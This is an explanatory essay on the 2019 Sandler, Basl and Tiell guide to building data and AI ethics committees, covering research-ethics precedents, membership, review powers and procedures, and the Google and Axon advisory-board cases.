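# "Building Data and AI Ethics Committees", the 2019 report by Ronald Sandler, John Basl and Steven Tiell

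## What is the report, and why did its authors favour ethics committees?

*Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* is a guide for organizations that are thinking of setting up an ethics committee, a standing group that advises or rules on the ethics of an organization's projects involving personal data, machine learning or other kinds of AI. Accenture, a large consulting and technology-services company, and the Ethics Institute at Northeastern University in Boston released it together in August 2019. Its examples suit readers from banks to hospitals and public agencies. It does not recommend a particular design. Most of its 24 pages cover the questions an organization has to answer before a committee can do useful work, such as who should sit on it, which projects it should see, and whether it can stop one. It bases those questions on the committees that already oversee medical research,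 animal experiments and work with embryonic stem cells.

The authorship is slightly unclear. Ronald Sandler and John Basl were philosophy professors at Northeastern, where Sandler directed the Ethics Institute, and Steven Tiell led responsible innovation at Accenture Labs. Khalida Sarwari's announcement for the university, *Northeastern researchers team up with Accenture to offer a road map* (2019), credits the framework to Sandler and Basl, and a photo caption on another Northeastern page names only them as authors. The report's last page gives contact details for all three men under two headings, "Accenture Contact" and "Author Information", so Tiell may appear there only as the firm's contact. Forbes, in *'The Algorithm Made Me Do It'* (2020), named all three as authors. The exact release date is also slightly unclear. The Wall Street Journal, in *How to Build an AI Ethics Committee* (2019),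 expected the report on Friday 30 August, but Accenture's own page about it was dated 20 August.

Accenture had something to gain, since it sells advice to clients in more than 120 countries, and Tiell said in the announcement that the issue was "top of mind" for them. The report calls building a committee "a substantial undertaking" and suggests that smaller organizations may need outside experts, and consultancies do this kind of work. Seven of the report's eighteen notes cite Accenture's own publications. But the text promotes no Accenture service, and its licence lets anyone reuse it for non-commercial purposes. The firm's point of view shows mainly in the reasons the report gives organizations for acting at all.

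### The problem and the eight options

In 2019 most organizations treated data as a matter of complying with the law, especially privacy law. Sandler, Basl and Tiell thought this was not enough. The law lags behind practice, so companies often have to decide what they may do with a new kind of data or model before legislators have considered it. Customers and employees also expect companies to do more than obey the law. Many organizations had published statements of values to address what the law didn't cover, and the report's notes list several, including Microsoft's and Google's. But these statements had had "limited success" in changing practices, decisions or products.

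The report cites no study for that last claim, though the value of its advice depends on why the statements changed so little. A committee that works through cases would help if staff did not know how to apply a word like "fairness" to a product. But if managers preferred not to be bound, they can ignore a committee as easily as a published statement.

"Building Data and AI Ethics Committees" appeals largely to an organization's self-interest. It argues that an organization able to handle ethical questions will keep people's trust, manage its liabilities and make its stated values usable. Such an organization can also help to shape good governance "rather than inviting strict oversight". Avoiding strict oversight is a good reason for a company to act, but a less obvious one for members of the public who might want that oversight.

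The report lists eight ways to build what it terms ethics capacity, the ability to notice ethical issues and deal with them:

- appoint a chief data or AI officer whose duties include ethics;
- assemble a high-level ethics advisory group, as Google did in March 2019;
- build privacy and ethics risk assessments into decision-making;
- give employees training and guidelines on responsible data practices;
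- create tools or incentives that encourage employees to flag problematic uses of data;
- certify or audit data sources and AI uses against clear standards;
- put people who represent legal, ethical and social perspectives on project teams;
- create an ethics committee that guides both data policy and concrete decisions about data and AI.

Sandler, Basl and Tiell treat the eight as complementary parts of a larger system. A chief ethics officer might chair the committee, for instance, and some of its members might run the training. Unlike the advisory group, the committee deals with particular cases.

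### Four reasons for a committee

In 2019, Sandler, Basl and Tiell saw no established discipline of data ethics in which an organization could look up answers. A compliance department can't supply them either, because it can only check conduct against existing rules. Someone therefore has to work out the answers, and they give four reasons why a well-designed committee is suited to the job.

A committee pools expertise. A decision about an automated loan system may require knowledge of statistics, discrimination law and moral argument, and few people know all three. A committee can also respond to new technology, since its members can consider applications that no existing rule covers. It builds standards and precedents that make later cases easier, and other organizations benefit too if it shares them. It also preserves institutional knowledge that would otherwise be lost when staff leave.

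An able ethics officer with good files could provide some of these benefits, particularly quick responses and institutional memory. Pooled expertise and the slow growth of precedent are harder to get from one person, and they make up most of the case for a committee. But the report doesn't compare committees with the alternatives. In *Data Ethics*, Basl and Sandler describe the underlying research project as weighing review boards against other strategies, such as a model based on compliance and training. The published guide gives that model one clause, which calls it "inadequate". The report explains why a committee might help, but not why it would help more than, say, an ethics specialist on every project team.

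### The committees it learned from

Sandler said in Northeastern's announcement that good guidance on data ethics committees did not exist, so he and Basl asked themselves, "why don't we take what we've learned from other contexts". The lessons came from four kinds of committee.

The best known is the Institutional Review Board (IRB), the US committee that must approve federally regulated or funded research on human subjects before it begins. IRBs arose in response to research scandals, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of syphilis at Tuskegee that enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with the disease and some without. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the men with syphilis were not offered it until the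 Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions that sought federal health-research money to set up review boards, and in 1991 federal agencies adopted a shared set of regulations known as the Common Rule. Sandler, Basl and Tiell also point to the Willowbrook studies on children. In both cases, they write, researchers misled their subjects, chose vulnerable people and exposed them to unnecessary harm.

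An IRB works from three values: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. General principles such as informed consent, fair selection of subjects and harm minimization put those values into effect. Research is too varied for a statute to spell out what each principle requires in every study, so the law leaves that judgment to the board. Researchers send the board a protocol, a detailed plan of the study that includes the number of subjects and how they will give consent, and may not start until the board approves it. Sandler, Basl and Tiell most want to carry over to AI this arrangement, in which broad values are fixed and a group of people decides case by case what they mean.

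Institutional Animal Care and Use Committees (IACUCs) review research on laboratory animals. US law requires strict review of research on many vertebrates, including primates, but none for research on invertebrates. Committee members ask whether an experiment is likely to produce useful knowledge and whether the researchers have limited harm to the animals as far as that aim allows. Specialists sum up the duty to limit harm as replacement, reduction and refinement, the "3Rs", which also appear in *When is stem cell-related research ethical?*, a recent ethics framework.

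Hospital ethics committees advise on policy, clinical dilemmas and the care of individual patients. According to Aulisio's *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (2016), about 1 per cent of US hospitals had one in the early 1980s, and more than 90 per cent did by the late 1990s.

The closest precedent for a technology company is the Embryonic Stem Cell Research Oversight committee, or ESCRO. In 2001 the US government restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but it wrote no rules for privately funded work, which continued. In *Guidelines Released for Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005), the National Academies, private bodies that advise the country on science, urged every institution in the field to create an ESCRO with scientific, legal and ethical experts and members of the public. The Academies wrote the guidelines without government involvement,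 and compliance was voluntary. The full text, *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005), cites the example of scientists who governed their own work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. An ESCRO was to oversee the making and use of cell lines, approve the scientific merit of protocols, check compliance, keep registries and help to educate researchers.

The profession had built review committees for stem-cell research when the technology was new, the public was uneasy and there was no regulator. Sandler, Basl and Tiell saw AI in roughly the same position in 2019. The stem-cell committees lasted, though unevenly. King and Perrin (2014), in *Ethical issues in stem cell research and therapy*, found that many institutions had set them up while others relied on their IRBs or animal committees, and that some people doubted whether the field still needed a specialized body. *Rethinking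 Human Embryo Research Policies*, from 2021, notes that the US still had no federal requirement for local oversight of human embryo research.

### How far the analogy holds

In 2019, a company's AI ethics committee lacked two things that an IRB has. The first is legal force. A scientist who skips IRB review of federally funded work breaks federal rules, while a product manager who skips an ethics committee breaks, at most, a company policy that the executives who wrote it can change. The second is a settled standard of judgment. The law largely supplies one for research on humans and animals, as the report acknowledges, but it did not supply one for data and AI.

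ESCROs do not fully answer the first difficulty, because they managed without a federal mandate but still depended on outside pressure. The National Academies called on private funders, journals and professional societies to require adherence to the guidelines. *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* explains that California's stem-cell funding agency then made a review committee a condition of its grants. Stanford University later made review a condition of funding for AI research. Researchers cannot receive grant money from a major AI funding programme there until they have been through its Ethics and Society Review, the subject of *ESR* (2021). Of the researchers who answered its surveys and interviews, 58 per cent felt that the process had influenced the design of their project. A company that builds products with its own money has no outside funder to impose such a condition.

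ESCROs also had specific rules from the start. The guidelines that created them banned growing research embryos for more than 14 days, paying donors and using cloning to produce a child. A new AI committee in 2019 had terms like "fairness" and "transparency", and had to work out for itself what they prohibited.

Sandler, Basl and Tiell state that organizations have used committee oversight "effectively" in these fields, but they offer no evidence of results. Little such evidence existed, at least for IRBs. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, one of three independent boards approved a study of a fictitious medical device. GAO found in 2023 that the two federal agencies responsible for about 2,300 US boards had never assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people, partly because no validated measure exists. One of the agencies aimed to do only three or four routine inspections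 a year. The health department has since gathered experts to discuss how to measure effectiveness, but it has not adopted a new method. These findings don't prove that IRBs fail, but they do mean that the report borrowed from a long-established model with little measured evidence of success.

Other scholars doubted that the IRB model suits AI even in health research, its usual field. *Governing AI-Driven Health Research* (Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined how IRBs in universities and industry handle health research that uses AI. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020), which shares a co-author with that paper, summarises two of its criticisms. IRBs often lack the technical expertise to judge AI projects, and a committee that a company pays for may have a conflict of interest. Friesen's group also objected that IRBs review only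 what counts as "research", and would have risk and uncertainty determine what gets reviewed instead. In Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, gives the example of a widely used algorithm for identifying patients with complex needs, which underestimated the future needs of Black patients. No IRB oversaw it, because hospitals used it to manage cases and not to do research.

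Technology companies had meanwhile begun to set up their own review bodies. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists Microsoft Research's ethics review programme, which dates from 2013, and a committee that Google DeepMind set up in 2019. Friesen told Relias Media that the industry's boards had copied only some features of IRBs, and that many were "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view". Her group recommended that members have clear authority over approval and make decisions transparently.

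Only some of these criticisms apply to the 2019 report. A company can put data scientists on its committee and send it any project, including ones that aren't research. The committee may even have more freedom than a university board. Margaret Levi, a co-founder of the Stanford review, points out that the law forbids IRBs to weigh a study's downstream consequences for society, and this ban doesn't apply to company committees. The expertise problem is probably real, but the evidence for it is largely opinion. *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* (Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) reviewed 28 papers and concluded that research ethics boards lack the knowledge and tools to assess AI, but its criteria admitted commentaries and editorials. Conflict of interest is the strongest criticism. A university board also reviews its own institution's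 research, but federal rules back its refusals, whereas a company committee reviewing its employer's products has only the authority the employer gives it.

Sandler, Basl and Tiell conceded that no single analogue is perfect and that no data or AI ethics committee yet had an established record of working well. "We don't think we've got it all figured out," Sandler said in the announcement. They therefore offered questions instead of a template, grouped under five headings: function, ethical content, membership, position and powers, and procedures. Function comes first, because a body that gives broad policy advice needs different members and powers from one that decides hard cases.

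## What should guide the committee's judgments, and who should sit on it?

Suppose a bank plans to use machine learning in lending and must choose whether its ethics committee will advise on policy or rule on cases. A policy committee might draft a rule about which customer data any lending model may use. It could meet a few times a year, and its members would need seniority more than the ability to read code. A case committee would have to examine a specific model and rule on it before launch. It would need someone who understands the model, a written standard to judge it by, and enough authority that the lending team can't ignore the ruling.

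Sandler, Basl and Tiell give only one paragraph to the choice of what should guide a committee's judgments, despite its importance. They also say that an organization should define success for its committee, and that some organizations will mainly want to reduce liability while others will want to promote good social outcomes. These aims can conflict. A committee that exists to reduce liability has little reason to consider a harm that customers are unlikely to discover. If the organization doesn't decide which aim comes first, the committee will have to decide during a dispute.

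Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, give a longer list of possible jobs, which one board can combine. A board might advise the company's directors, oversee the release of models and research, help with risk assessments, review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethics principles, or hear from whistleblowers. Their discussion shows why a board's job should determine its membership. Reviewing a company's risk management takes specialized knowledge that most people on an ethics board lack, and more time than part-time members can give. Employees will bring whistleblowing reports to a board only if they trust it, and at least one member should have experience of handling such cases.

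### From values to working rules

The committee also needs what Sandler, Basl and Tiell call ethical content to guide its judgments. They divide it into three layers. Foundational values, such as autonomy or justice, are what the committee exists to protect. Core principles are general rules that serve those values. Substantive content and deliberative resources are the detailed standards, cases and precedents that specify what a principle requires in practice.

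The report's main example is a financial-services company that starts from the value of fairness and adopts the principle that it will not treat people differently because of irrelevant features, such as their names or neighbourhoods. To help put this principle into practice, the company tells applicants which factors decided their case, in a standard, accessible format.

Each step takes judgment. Neighbourhood may well help a model predict who will repay a loan, so if the company calls it irrelevant, it has to mean that neighbourhood is an unfair basis for the decision even when it predicts repayment. Telling applicants the deciding factors also doesn't fully satisfy the principle. It helps them spot mistakes, but a model that never sees an address can still infer the neighbourhood from other data, and a list of factors may not reveal that. The company would also have to test the model's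 decisions.

The committee has to do just as much work to apply explainability, the principle that people should get adequate reasons for decisions about them. It must choose whether the company explains a decision by writing a narrative, listing the factors, or showing similar cases that it decided the same way. It must also decide whether a customer can discuss the decision with staff, how much background knowledge or fluency in the language an explanation may assume, and whether high-stakes decisions call for a fuller explanation.

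Medicine has already done this kind of work on informed consent, a principle that serves patient autonomy and respect for persons. Bioethicists usually take it to require that the patient receive clear, accurate and relevant information, understand it, and decide voluntarily. Someone still has to decide how much understanding is enough and when a doctor's advice becomes pressure. In an emergency, a patient may be unable to consent. Respect for the person's life then often justifies treatment, but if the patient has left a valid directive refusing it, respect for autonomy may take precedence. Settling such a case requires considering the values behind informed consent as well as the principle itself.

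Sandler, Basl and Tiell argue that privacy and transparency matter because they serve more basic values. They value privacy because control over information about oneself supports autonomy and protects people from harm and discrimination, and they value transparency where it promotes autonomy, respect or fair procedures. A committee that knows why customers need an explanation can tell whether a particular explanation is good enough. For example, full technical documentation might be transparent but useless to a rejected applicant who wants to know how to qualify next time.

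The guide's argument about privacy is open to dispute. Suppose an employee secretly reads a customer's messages and never acts on them. The customer suffers no discrimination and no obvious harm, yet most people would think the employee had wronged her. A defender of the guide could reply that the employee violated her autonomy, but autonomy must then mean more than the freedom to make one's own choices. Even a committee that accepts the argument should not treat the absence of measurable harm as proof that a project respects privacy.

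Organizations may also start from different values. A child and family agency might prioritize child welfare and parental rights, while a bank might prioritize fairness, its duties to clients and minimizing risk. Child welfare and parental rights can conflict, and the bank still has to decide whose risk to minimize. Sandler, Basl and Tiell leave such questions to each committee, but they concede that no committee can develop all the necessary cases and standards alone. They hope committees, researchers and policymakers will develop them together.

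### Five standards of judgment

Since the law supplies no settled test for data and AI, Accenture's guide offers five possible standards:

- whether the project advances the organization's aims and foundational values enough to justify the organizational and social risks or costs;
- whether it is likely to violate a hard constraint, such as a legal requirement or a fundamental commitment of the organization;
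- whether an impartial citizen would judge that the organization had shown due diligence in considering the ethical implications;
- whether the organization could get the same benefits in a way that fits its values better, without significant undue burden or cost;
- whether the risk to its reputation is large enough to damage the brand.

Some of these tests are only loosely about ethics. A harmful project would pass the brand test if no outsider noticed it, and a defensible but unpopular one could fail. The test of risks and costs weighs the organization's aims against harm to society, so a very profitable project might pass despite real harm to the public. The impartial citizen judges only how carefully the company thought, and careful people can reach the wrong answer. The hard constraints prohibit only what would break the law or the promises the organization has chosen to make. The search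 for a better alternative is probably the most useful of the five in daily work, because it makes a team look for a less harmful design, but the word "undue" lets the company decide how much it is willing to give up for one.

A committee could find that the bank's lending model meets all five standards even if it rejects reliable borrowers in one poor district more often than elsewhere. This could happen if the model were lawful and profitable, the team had kept careful records of its discussions, a fairer version would be expensive, and customers had no way to compare results. The standards might also conflict, with ethical arguments for a project and a brand argument against it. Because the guide does not rank the standards, the committee would have no rule for deciding which should prevail.

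Sandler, Basl and Tiell call the list illustrative and expect each organization to adapt it. A public agency that provides social services answers to citizens in a way that a private financial adviser does not. Such differences are a good reason to vary the standards between organizations, but not to leave them unranked within one. A committee could apply the hard constraints first and report its ethical findings separately from its advice about reputation, so that executives who put the brand ahead of ethics would have to do so openly.

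### Justice and explainability in the 2021 report

In *Create an Ethics Committee to Keep Your AI Initiative in Check*, a Harvard Business Review article published a few months after the guide, Tiell (2019) separates bias, which is a feature of a statistical model, from fairness, which is a judgment based on a community's values. A hiring model that learns from years in which a company employed few women will reproduce that pattern. To correct it, data scientists may deliberately add a bias of their own, for instance by rebalancing the historical data. So a committee has to decide what a fair result would be, rather than simply ask engineers to remove all bias.

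In *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (2021), Basl, Sandler and Tiell tried to show how to make such decisions. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published it that August. All three names are on the cover, but the contributors' page lists Basl and Sandler as authors and Tiell as contributing editor. Its footnotes credit the 2019 guide to Sandler and Basl alone, which adds to the doubt about Tiell's part in that guide.

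The later report concentrates on how to get from a general idea to specific guidance, which it calls specifying the "normative content". It also distinguishes more clearly between values, concepts and principles. In the 2019 guide, fairness is a foundational value in the lending example and a core principle two pages later. In the 2021 report, the foundational value beneath justice is the equal worth and political standing of people, and fairness and justice are concepts that express it. More specific principles follow, including equality of opportunity, priority for the worst off, and just deserts. Basl and colleagues think an organization should ask which of these principles apply to its own work and what they require there, and that it is a mistake to ask which one is the correct account of justice.

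"Building Data and AI Ethics Committees" compares a private financial company with a public social-service organization. Justice requires the financial company to commit at least to non-discrimination, equal treatment and equal access. The company might encourage applications from diverse communities, explain its refusals and take part in regular audits. The public organization has a mission to help particular groups, so justice may also require it to benefit the worst off and to presume that people are eligible for its services. The organization might therefore offer appeals, help people with their applications and seek out those who have not applied. Both organizations value justice, but a lending model fair enough for the company could be a poor guide to designing a benefits system.

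Transparency also takes different forms. A system is interpretable if experts can work out how it turns inputs into outputs. It is explainable if the organization can justify the system's decisions to the people concerned in terms they can understand. A system can be interpretable without being explainable, since an engineer might trace every step of a model's calculation and still not find a reason that would justify refusing someone a loan. An organization can also be open about why it uses an opaque system, or audit a sample of the system's decisions.

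For lending, Basl and colleagues recommend both interpretability and explainability in some form. Interpretability helps the lender check that it is obeying the law, and explanations let applicants see whether the lender treated them with respect. Their other main example is a reliable diagnostic tool for conditions where a missed diagnosis does little harm. They would accept an opaque tool here if its accuracy justifies the opacity and regular audits confirm that it stays accurate. The contrast is persuasive, but a committee would still have to decide how much harm counts as little, and patients and the hospital might disagree about that.

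The 2021 report is stricter than the guide about what may outweigh justice. In the guide, the organization's aims can help justify a social harm. In the later report, an organization may compromise on one principle of justice only if another matters more in that setting, and it must include the most affected communities in identifying the principles. According to the report, justice may also sometimes rule out using AI. For instance, a society might keep trial by jury even if an algorithm could identify the guilty more accurately.

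Basl and colleagues warn that ethical principles are "platitudes" and "ethics washing" unless they come with commitments specific enough to guide action and be measured. Ethics washing means signalling a commitment to ethics without acting on it. Their own examples are only partly specific. They recommend audits, but they do not say how large a gap between groups should make a lender withdraw its model. Even a specific commitment can be ethics washing, because a company can write a measurable standard and then ignore the measurements.

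### The members

The guide recommends a mix of members because a committee will face a range of questions. Technical experts explain the system to the other members. Ethical experts clarify ideas such as fairness, help the group reason carefully and bring in comparable cases from fields such as public health. Lawyers check that a project is legal and point out where the law is silent or unclear. Subject-matter experts know the setting in which people will use the system. Case workers in a social-service agency, for example, can foresee how a new model will change their work and which clients will be worse off. Citizen participants raise the public's concerns and can help counter conflicts of interest.

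A hypothetical committee on data use turns these five kinds of expertise into nine roles:

- a data scientist;
- a project manager;
- an information ethicist;
- a social scientist;
- an expert on the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law;
- an in-house lawyer or other representative of the organization;
- a subject-matter specialist;
- a consumer or client advocate;
- a community representative.

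A hospital's committee would need different people from a bank's. One person may fill two roles, and the guide suggests that the citizen representative might also serve as the ethics expert if the organization doesn't have one. That would save money, but a trained ethicist may know little about how a rejected borrower sees the bank.

The guide also recommends including citizens on the committee only "in some cases". Basl went further in Northeastern University's announcement, listing "members of an affected community" among the people an organization will need. The difference matters for a lending model, because a citizen with good credit may not notice what troubles people the bank turns away.

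Experience with research boards suggests that a seat alone may not give lay and outside members much influence. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* found that these members tend to see their role as offering a non-scientific view, not as speaking for vulnerable groups. Most concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists for the rest. According to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, however, the 28 non-scientists on 14 boards at the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, felt that their colleagues listened to them. But studies at academic health centres found that non-scientists and outside members felt ill prepared and not respected. A company that wants more than a token citizen should therefore explain the role clearly and train the person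 to question technical claims.

### Independence and confidentiality

Most of the people in the nine-role committee could be employees of the company whose products they judge. Sandler, Basl and Tiell note that animal and stem-cell committees often include at least one person from outside the institution, and they suggest that AI committees do the same. But a single outsider on a committee of nine couldn't win a vote alone. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each IRB to have at least one member with no other tie to the institution, and bars members from reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to provide information. The guide has no such rule about conflicts of interest, so a project manager could vote on her own project.

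A company can also influence the result by choosing who sits on the committee. The guide tells organizations to set clear rules for choosing, replacing and removing members and to consider term limits, but it does not say who should choose the members. Tiell adds that a company should be able to explain why it selected each person and to whom the committee answers. Schuett and colleagues would often have a special formation committee appoint the first members, and they think a board is more independent if its members then choose their own successors. They would require a special majority and a special reason to remove a member, and would not let the company remove people because it dislikes their decisions.

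A committee's first appointments can go badly. Months before the guide came out, Google announced an external advisory council that included members many people found objectionable. Employees petitioned against them, and the company closed the council about a week after announcing it. The guide mentions the council but doesn't discuss why it failed.

Accenture's guide doesn't set a specific committee size. A small organization might have one small committee that often consults outside experts. A very large organization might have several committees for different kinds of work and another above them, perhaps drawn from their members, to keep decisions consistent. Schuett and colleagues suggest that membership should grow with the number of cases. A larger board can be more diverse and is less affected by one member's conflict of interest, but a smaller board can reach agreement more easily.

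Members who work for the company also need to be able to object without risking their careers. Sandler, Basl and Tiell recommend policies against retaliation, or some form of anonymity. One member might report the committee's decisions while individual votes and comments stay anonymous. Some IRBs already do something like this. *From anonymity to “open doors”*, an interview study of people who work on IRBs, describes reviewers who did not want to offend senior colleagues who might affect their careers. One institution let reviewers choose whether to reveal themselves and had staff pass on their questions, but a reviewer who couldn't talk directly to a researcher might take longer to sort out a problem. Anonymity would also be hard to maintain in a small corporate committee, since everyone will know who objected to the statistics if there is only one data scientist.

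Protecting committee members can conflict with earning the public's trust. Sandler, Basl and Tiell think openness about the committee's authority and results can build trust, but they also want its deliberations and findings to be confidential enough to protect the people on it. Keeping findings secret would undercut their hope that committees will share precedents. A company could publish each ruling and the reasons for it while withholding names, votes and trade secrets. Outsiders could then judge the reasoning, though they couldn't tell whether the community representative had voted against the ruling.

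## How much power should the committee have, and how should it review a project?

A committee's ruling on a lending model, however well reasoned, may have no effect if the committee first sees the model the day before launch or if the lending team can ignore the ruling. Sandler, Basl and Tiell therefore ask where in the organization the committee belongs, which projects it should review and what power it should have over them.

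### Position and purview

An organization can put its committee inside a department, keep it independent of every department, or rely on an outside body. A committee inside a bank's lending division would hear about new models early, but its members would report to the person whose targets depend on launching those models. A committee that reports to the chief executive avoids that problem, though it may hear about projects late.

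Few companies seem to have thought this choice through. For *Business Data Ethics* (2024), Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues interviewed 23 managers and advisers between 2017 and 2019, then surveyed companies in the months after the guide came out. About 32 per cent of survey respondents said a privacy officer had primary responsibility for the ethical risks of data analytics, and another 32 per cent named a legal or compliance executive. Only 14 per cent named a data ethics officer, and 11 per cent said no one in particular. The interviews suggest that privacy teams got the job "more by default than by design", because they already dealt with personal data.

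In a survey by Hirsch and colleagues, a third of the companies sent ethical risks to a committee or similar body for formal review, while about 40 per cent had only an informal process or none. The core sample had 31 respondents, so a third means about ten companies. The researchers recruited them through trade associations and think tanks concerned with privacy, so formal review was probably less common among companies in general.

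The next choice is purview, the set of projects the committee reviews. An organization can define it by sector (such as health care), by technology (such as facial recognition) or by activity (such as sharing data with outsiders). A purview defined by technology is easy to apply but can miss a simple scoring formula that does as much harm as a sophisticated model. Sandler, Basl and Tiell suggest that some areas may be so sensitive that every new project in them needs at least a preliminary review. Their examples are facial recognition, information about minors, genetic or medical data, and AI decisions about who is eligible for services, benefits or financial products. The lending model would fall in the last group. Projects on supply chains or user feedback could usually go ahead without review, but the people working on them could ask for one.

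The report's examples mostly concern an organization's own use of data, but some companies also consider how customers might use their technology. Hirsch and colleagues heard about one committee that considered whether to sell technology to a customer who might share it with the Chinese government for surveillance. A bank that buys its lending model from a supplier would also need a committee whose purview extends beyond the bank's own use of data.

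The timing of a review matters as much as its scope. At the start of a project, changes are cheap, but the bank wouldn't yet know how often the model makes mistakes. Just before launch it would know, but it would already have spent the money and might have promised a release date. If the committee waits until someone reports a problem, it depends on the project team to notice one. The guide's other option is for committee members to work with the team throughout, which makes ethics part of the design but may leave them judging their own work. For a high-stakes model, a short review at the start and a full one before launch would probably be worth the extra time.

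A committee also needs a way to find the projects it should review. One ethics specialist told Hirsch and colleagues that a team of 12 was trying to support 2,000 deployments around the world, and called its ability to catch problems "very spotty". Most of the companies the researchers spoke to instead placed a junior privacy or ethics specialist in each business unit. These specialists settled simple questions and sent hard ones to the centre.

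### From advice to a veto

An organization must decide separately whether teams have to consult the committee and whether they have to do what it says. In the weakest arrangement, consultation is voluntary and the findings are recommendations. In the strongest, a team needs permission to start or launch a project, and the committee can monitor the project and halt it. A committee with intermediate authority might write a report on ethical concerns for managers to consider, or require a team to watch for particular problems after launch.

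Sandler, Basl and Tiell think the strongest powers may suit only sensitive projects with wide effects on the organization or society, and may be "overly burdensome and inefficient" for other projects. They don't say which level of power a company should choose, although the only review they diagram is advisory.

The usual argument for giving the committee weaker powers is that review slows projects down. One person Hirsch and colleagues interviewed said of university-style review that "a month can be a killer for a project". Teams may also be more open with a committee that can't stop them. But a team under pressure to launch has little reason to accept advice that would delay the launch.

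Some committees in the study could cancel projects or contracts, while others could only make recommendations. Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee, Aether, vetoed major sales contracts. Some fast-moving technology firms gave hard decisions to one senior official with access to the chief executive. This was quicker than using a committee, but Hirsch and colleagues suspect it produced less careful decisions.

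### How a review works

In the guide's diagram, the project team first assesses its own project, chooses an expedited or a full review, and prepares a submission. The submission can be a written protocol, like those researchers send to an IRB, or a presentation at which members ask questions. Sandler, Basl and Tiell think a protocol suits a committee that gives permission, while a presentation suits one that gives advice. For a project that uses personal data, the team might explain how it collects, stores and anonymizes the data, who will have access and for what purpose, and what will prevent other projects from using the data without review.

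In an expedited review, one member or a small group reads the submission and either confirms that it raises no substantial issue or sends it to the full committee. Animal research committees do this when an experiment is unlikely to cause much pain. Expedited review saves time, but it relies on the team to describe the risks of a project it wants to launch. A committee could guard against understated risks by checking a random sample of the projects that teams call low-risk.

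The full committee may ask for clarification before it decides. It should settle in advance how many members make a quorum, whether votes are open or anonymous, what majority a project needs, and whether any member can block it alone. It also has to decide whether dissenting members may write their own report. The committees that Hirsch and colleagues describe generally worked by consensus. One manager said his group would "massage" a project until everyone accepted it, and that everyone always did. Consensus gives a lone objector the power to demand changes, but if a committee always reaches agreement, some objectors may have given up.

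The guide also tells organizations to set rules for how much notice the committee needs, how often it meets and how long a review may take. It doesn't discuss what happens if the committee misses its deadline. Approving projects by default would let them through unread when the committee is busy, but refusing them by default would allow a slow committee to stop a project without giving a reason.

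Someone should also review the committee. Outsiders could observe its meetings, experts could examine its past decisions, or an auditor could submit test cases, much as GAO sent review boards a fictitious medical device. Sandler, Basl and Tiell want these audits mainly to help the committee improve. Test cases would probably reveal the most, because members can't prepare for them as they can for an observer.

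### An illustration: one lending model, two committees

In a hypothetical example, a bank's team has built a model that approves or refuses personal loans. The team requests an expedited review because the model does not use applicants' addresses. The member who reads the submission refers it to the full committee of nine because the model determines who gets a financial product.

The committee asks how the model treats different districts. The team tests it on past borrowers who repaid their loans, and finds that it would have refused 8 per cent of them across the city but 16 per cent in one poor district. Six committee members think the gap is unfair. Three would accept it because the model is more accurate overall than the bank's loan officers.

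Suppose first that the committee is advisory. It issues what the guide calls an "Ethical Issues Profile", which describes the gap, suggests removing two variables that reveal where people live, and records the views of the committee members who disagreed. The head of lending reads it, decides retraining the model would take too long, and launches on schedule. She has broken no rule, but the profile may still have some effect, since the bank can't later claim it didn't know about the gap. She might have decided differently if the committee had also sent the profile to the board of directors.

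Now suppose the committee has approval power and a project needs six votes to launch. Only three members support the model as it stands, so it can't launch. The committee asks the team to bring the gap below three percentage points and resubmit the model. Seven weeks later, the team has cut the gap to two points. The committee approves the launch by eight votes to one, on condition that the team reports refusals by district every three months.

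Borrowers in the poor district do better under the second committee, but during the seven-week delay the bank keeps using its loan officers, who may treat that district even worse. A committee with approval power should therefore compare a new system with whatever it would replace. The bank also has to decide whether the chief executive can overrule the committee and, if so, whether she must give written reasons.

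### Google's council and Axon's board

The guide's notes cite two real bodies that show what can happen to outside advisers. One is Google's external council. Walker (2019) named its eight members on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They were to meet four times that year to discuss issues such as facial recognition. Within a week one person had declined to serve, Time reported, and Google ended the council on 4 April.

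The notes also cite a Bloomberg article from 6 April, "The Google AI Ethics Board With Actual Power Is Still Around", so Sandler, Basl and Tiell could have discussed the collapse. It is a pity they didn't, because the case was the best-known recent failure of such a body.

Google's council fell apart over who was on it, before it had given any advice, so its failure is weaker evidence about authority than it may look. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, point out that the members were unpaid outsiders whose advice Google's developers could ignore. But binding powers would not have prevented the dispute over membership, and might have made it fiercer.

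Axon's case is more informative because the company, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that had worked for several years. The board spent more than a year considering Taser-armed drones for police, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small pilot, in which police would use a drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun.

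A few weeks later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much larger plan, to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround them with live surveillance cameras. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Rappler reported that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project on 5 June, after one board member told Reuters that nine of the twelve were leaving.

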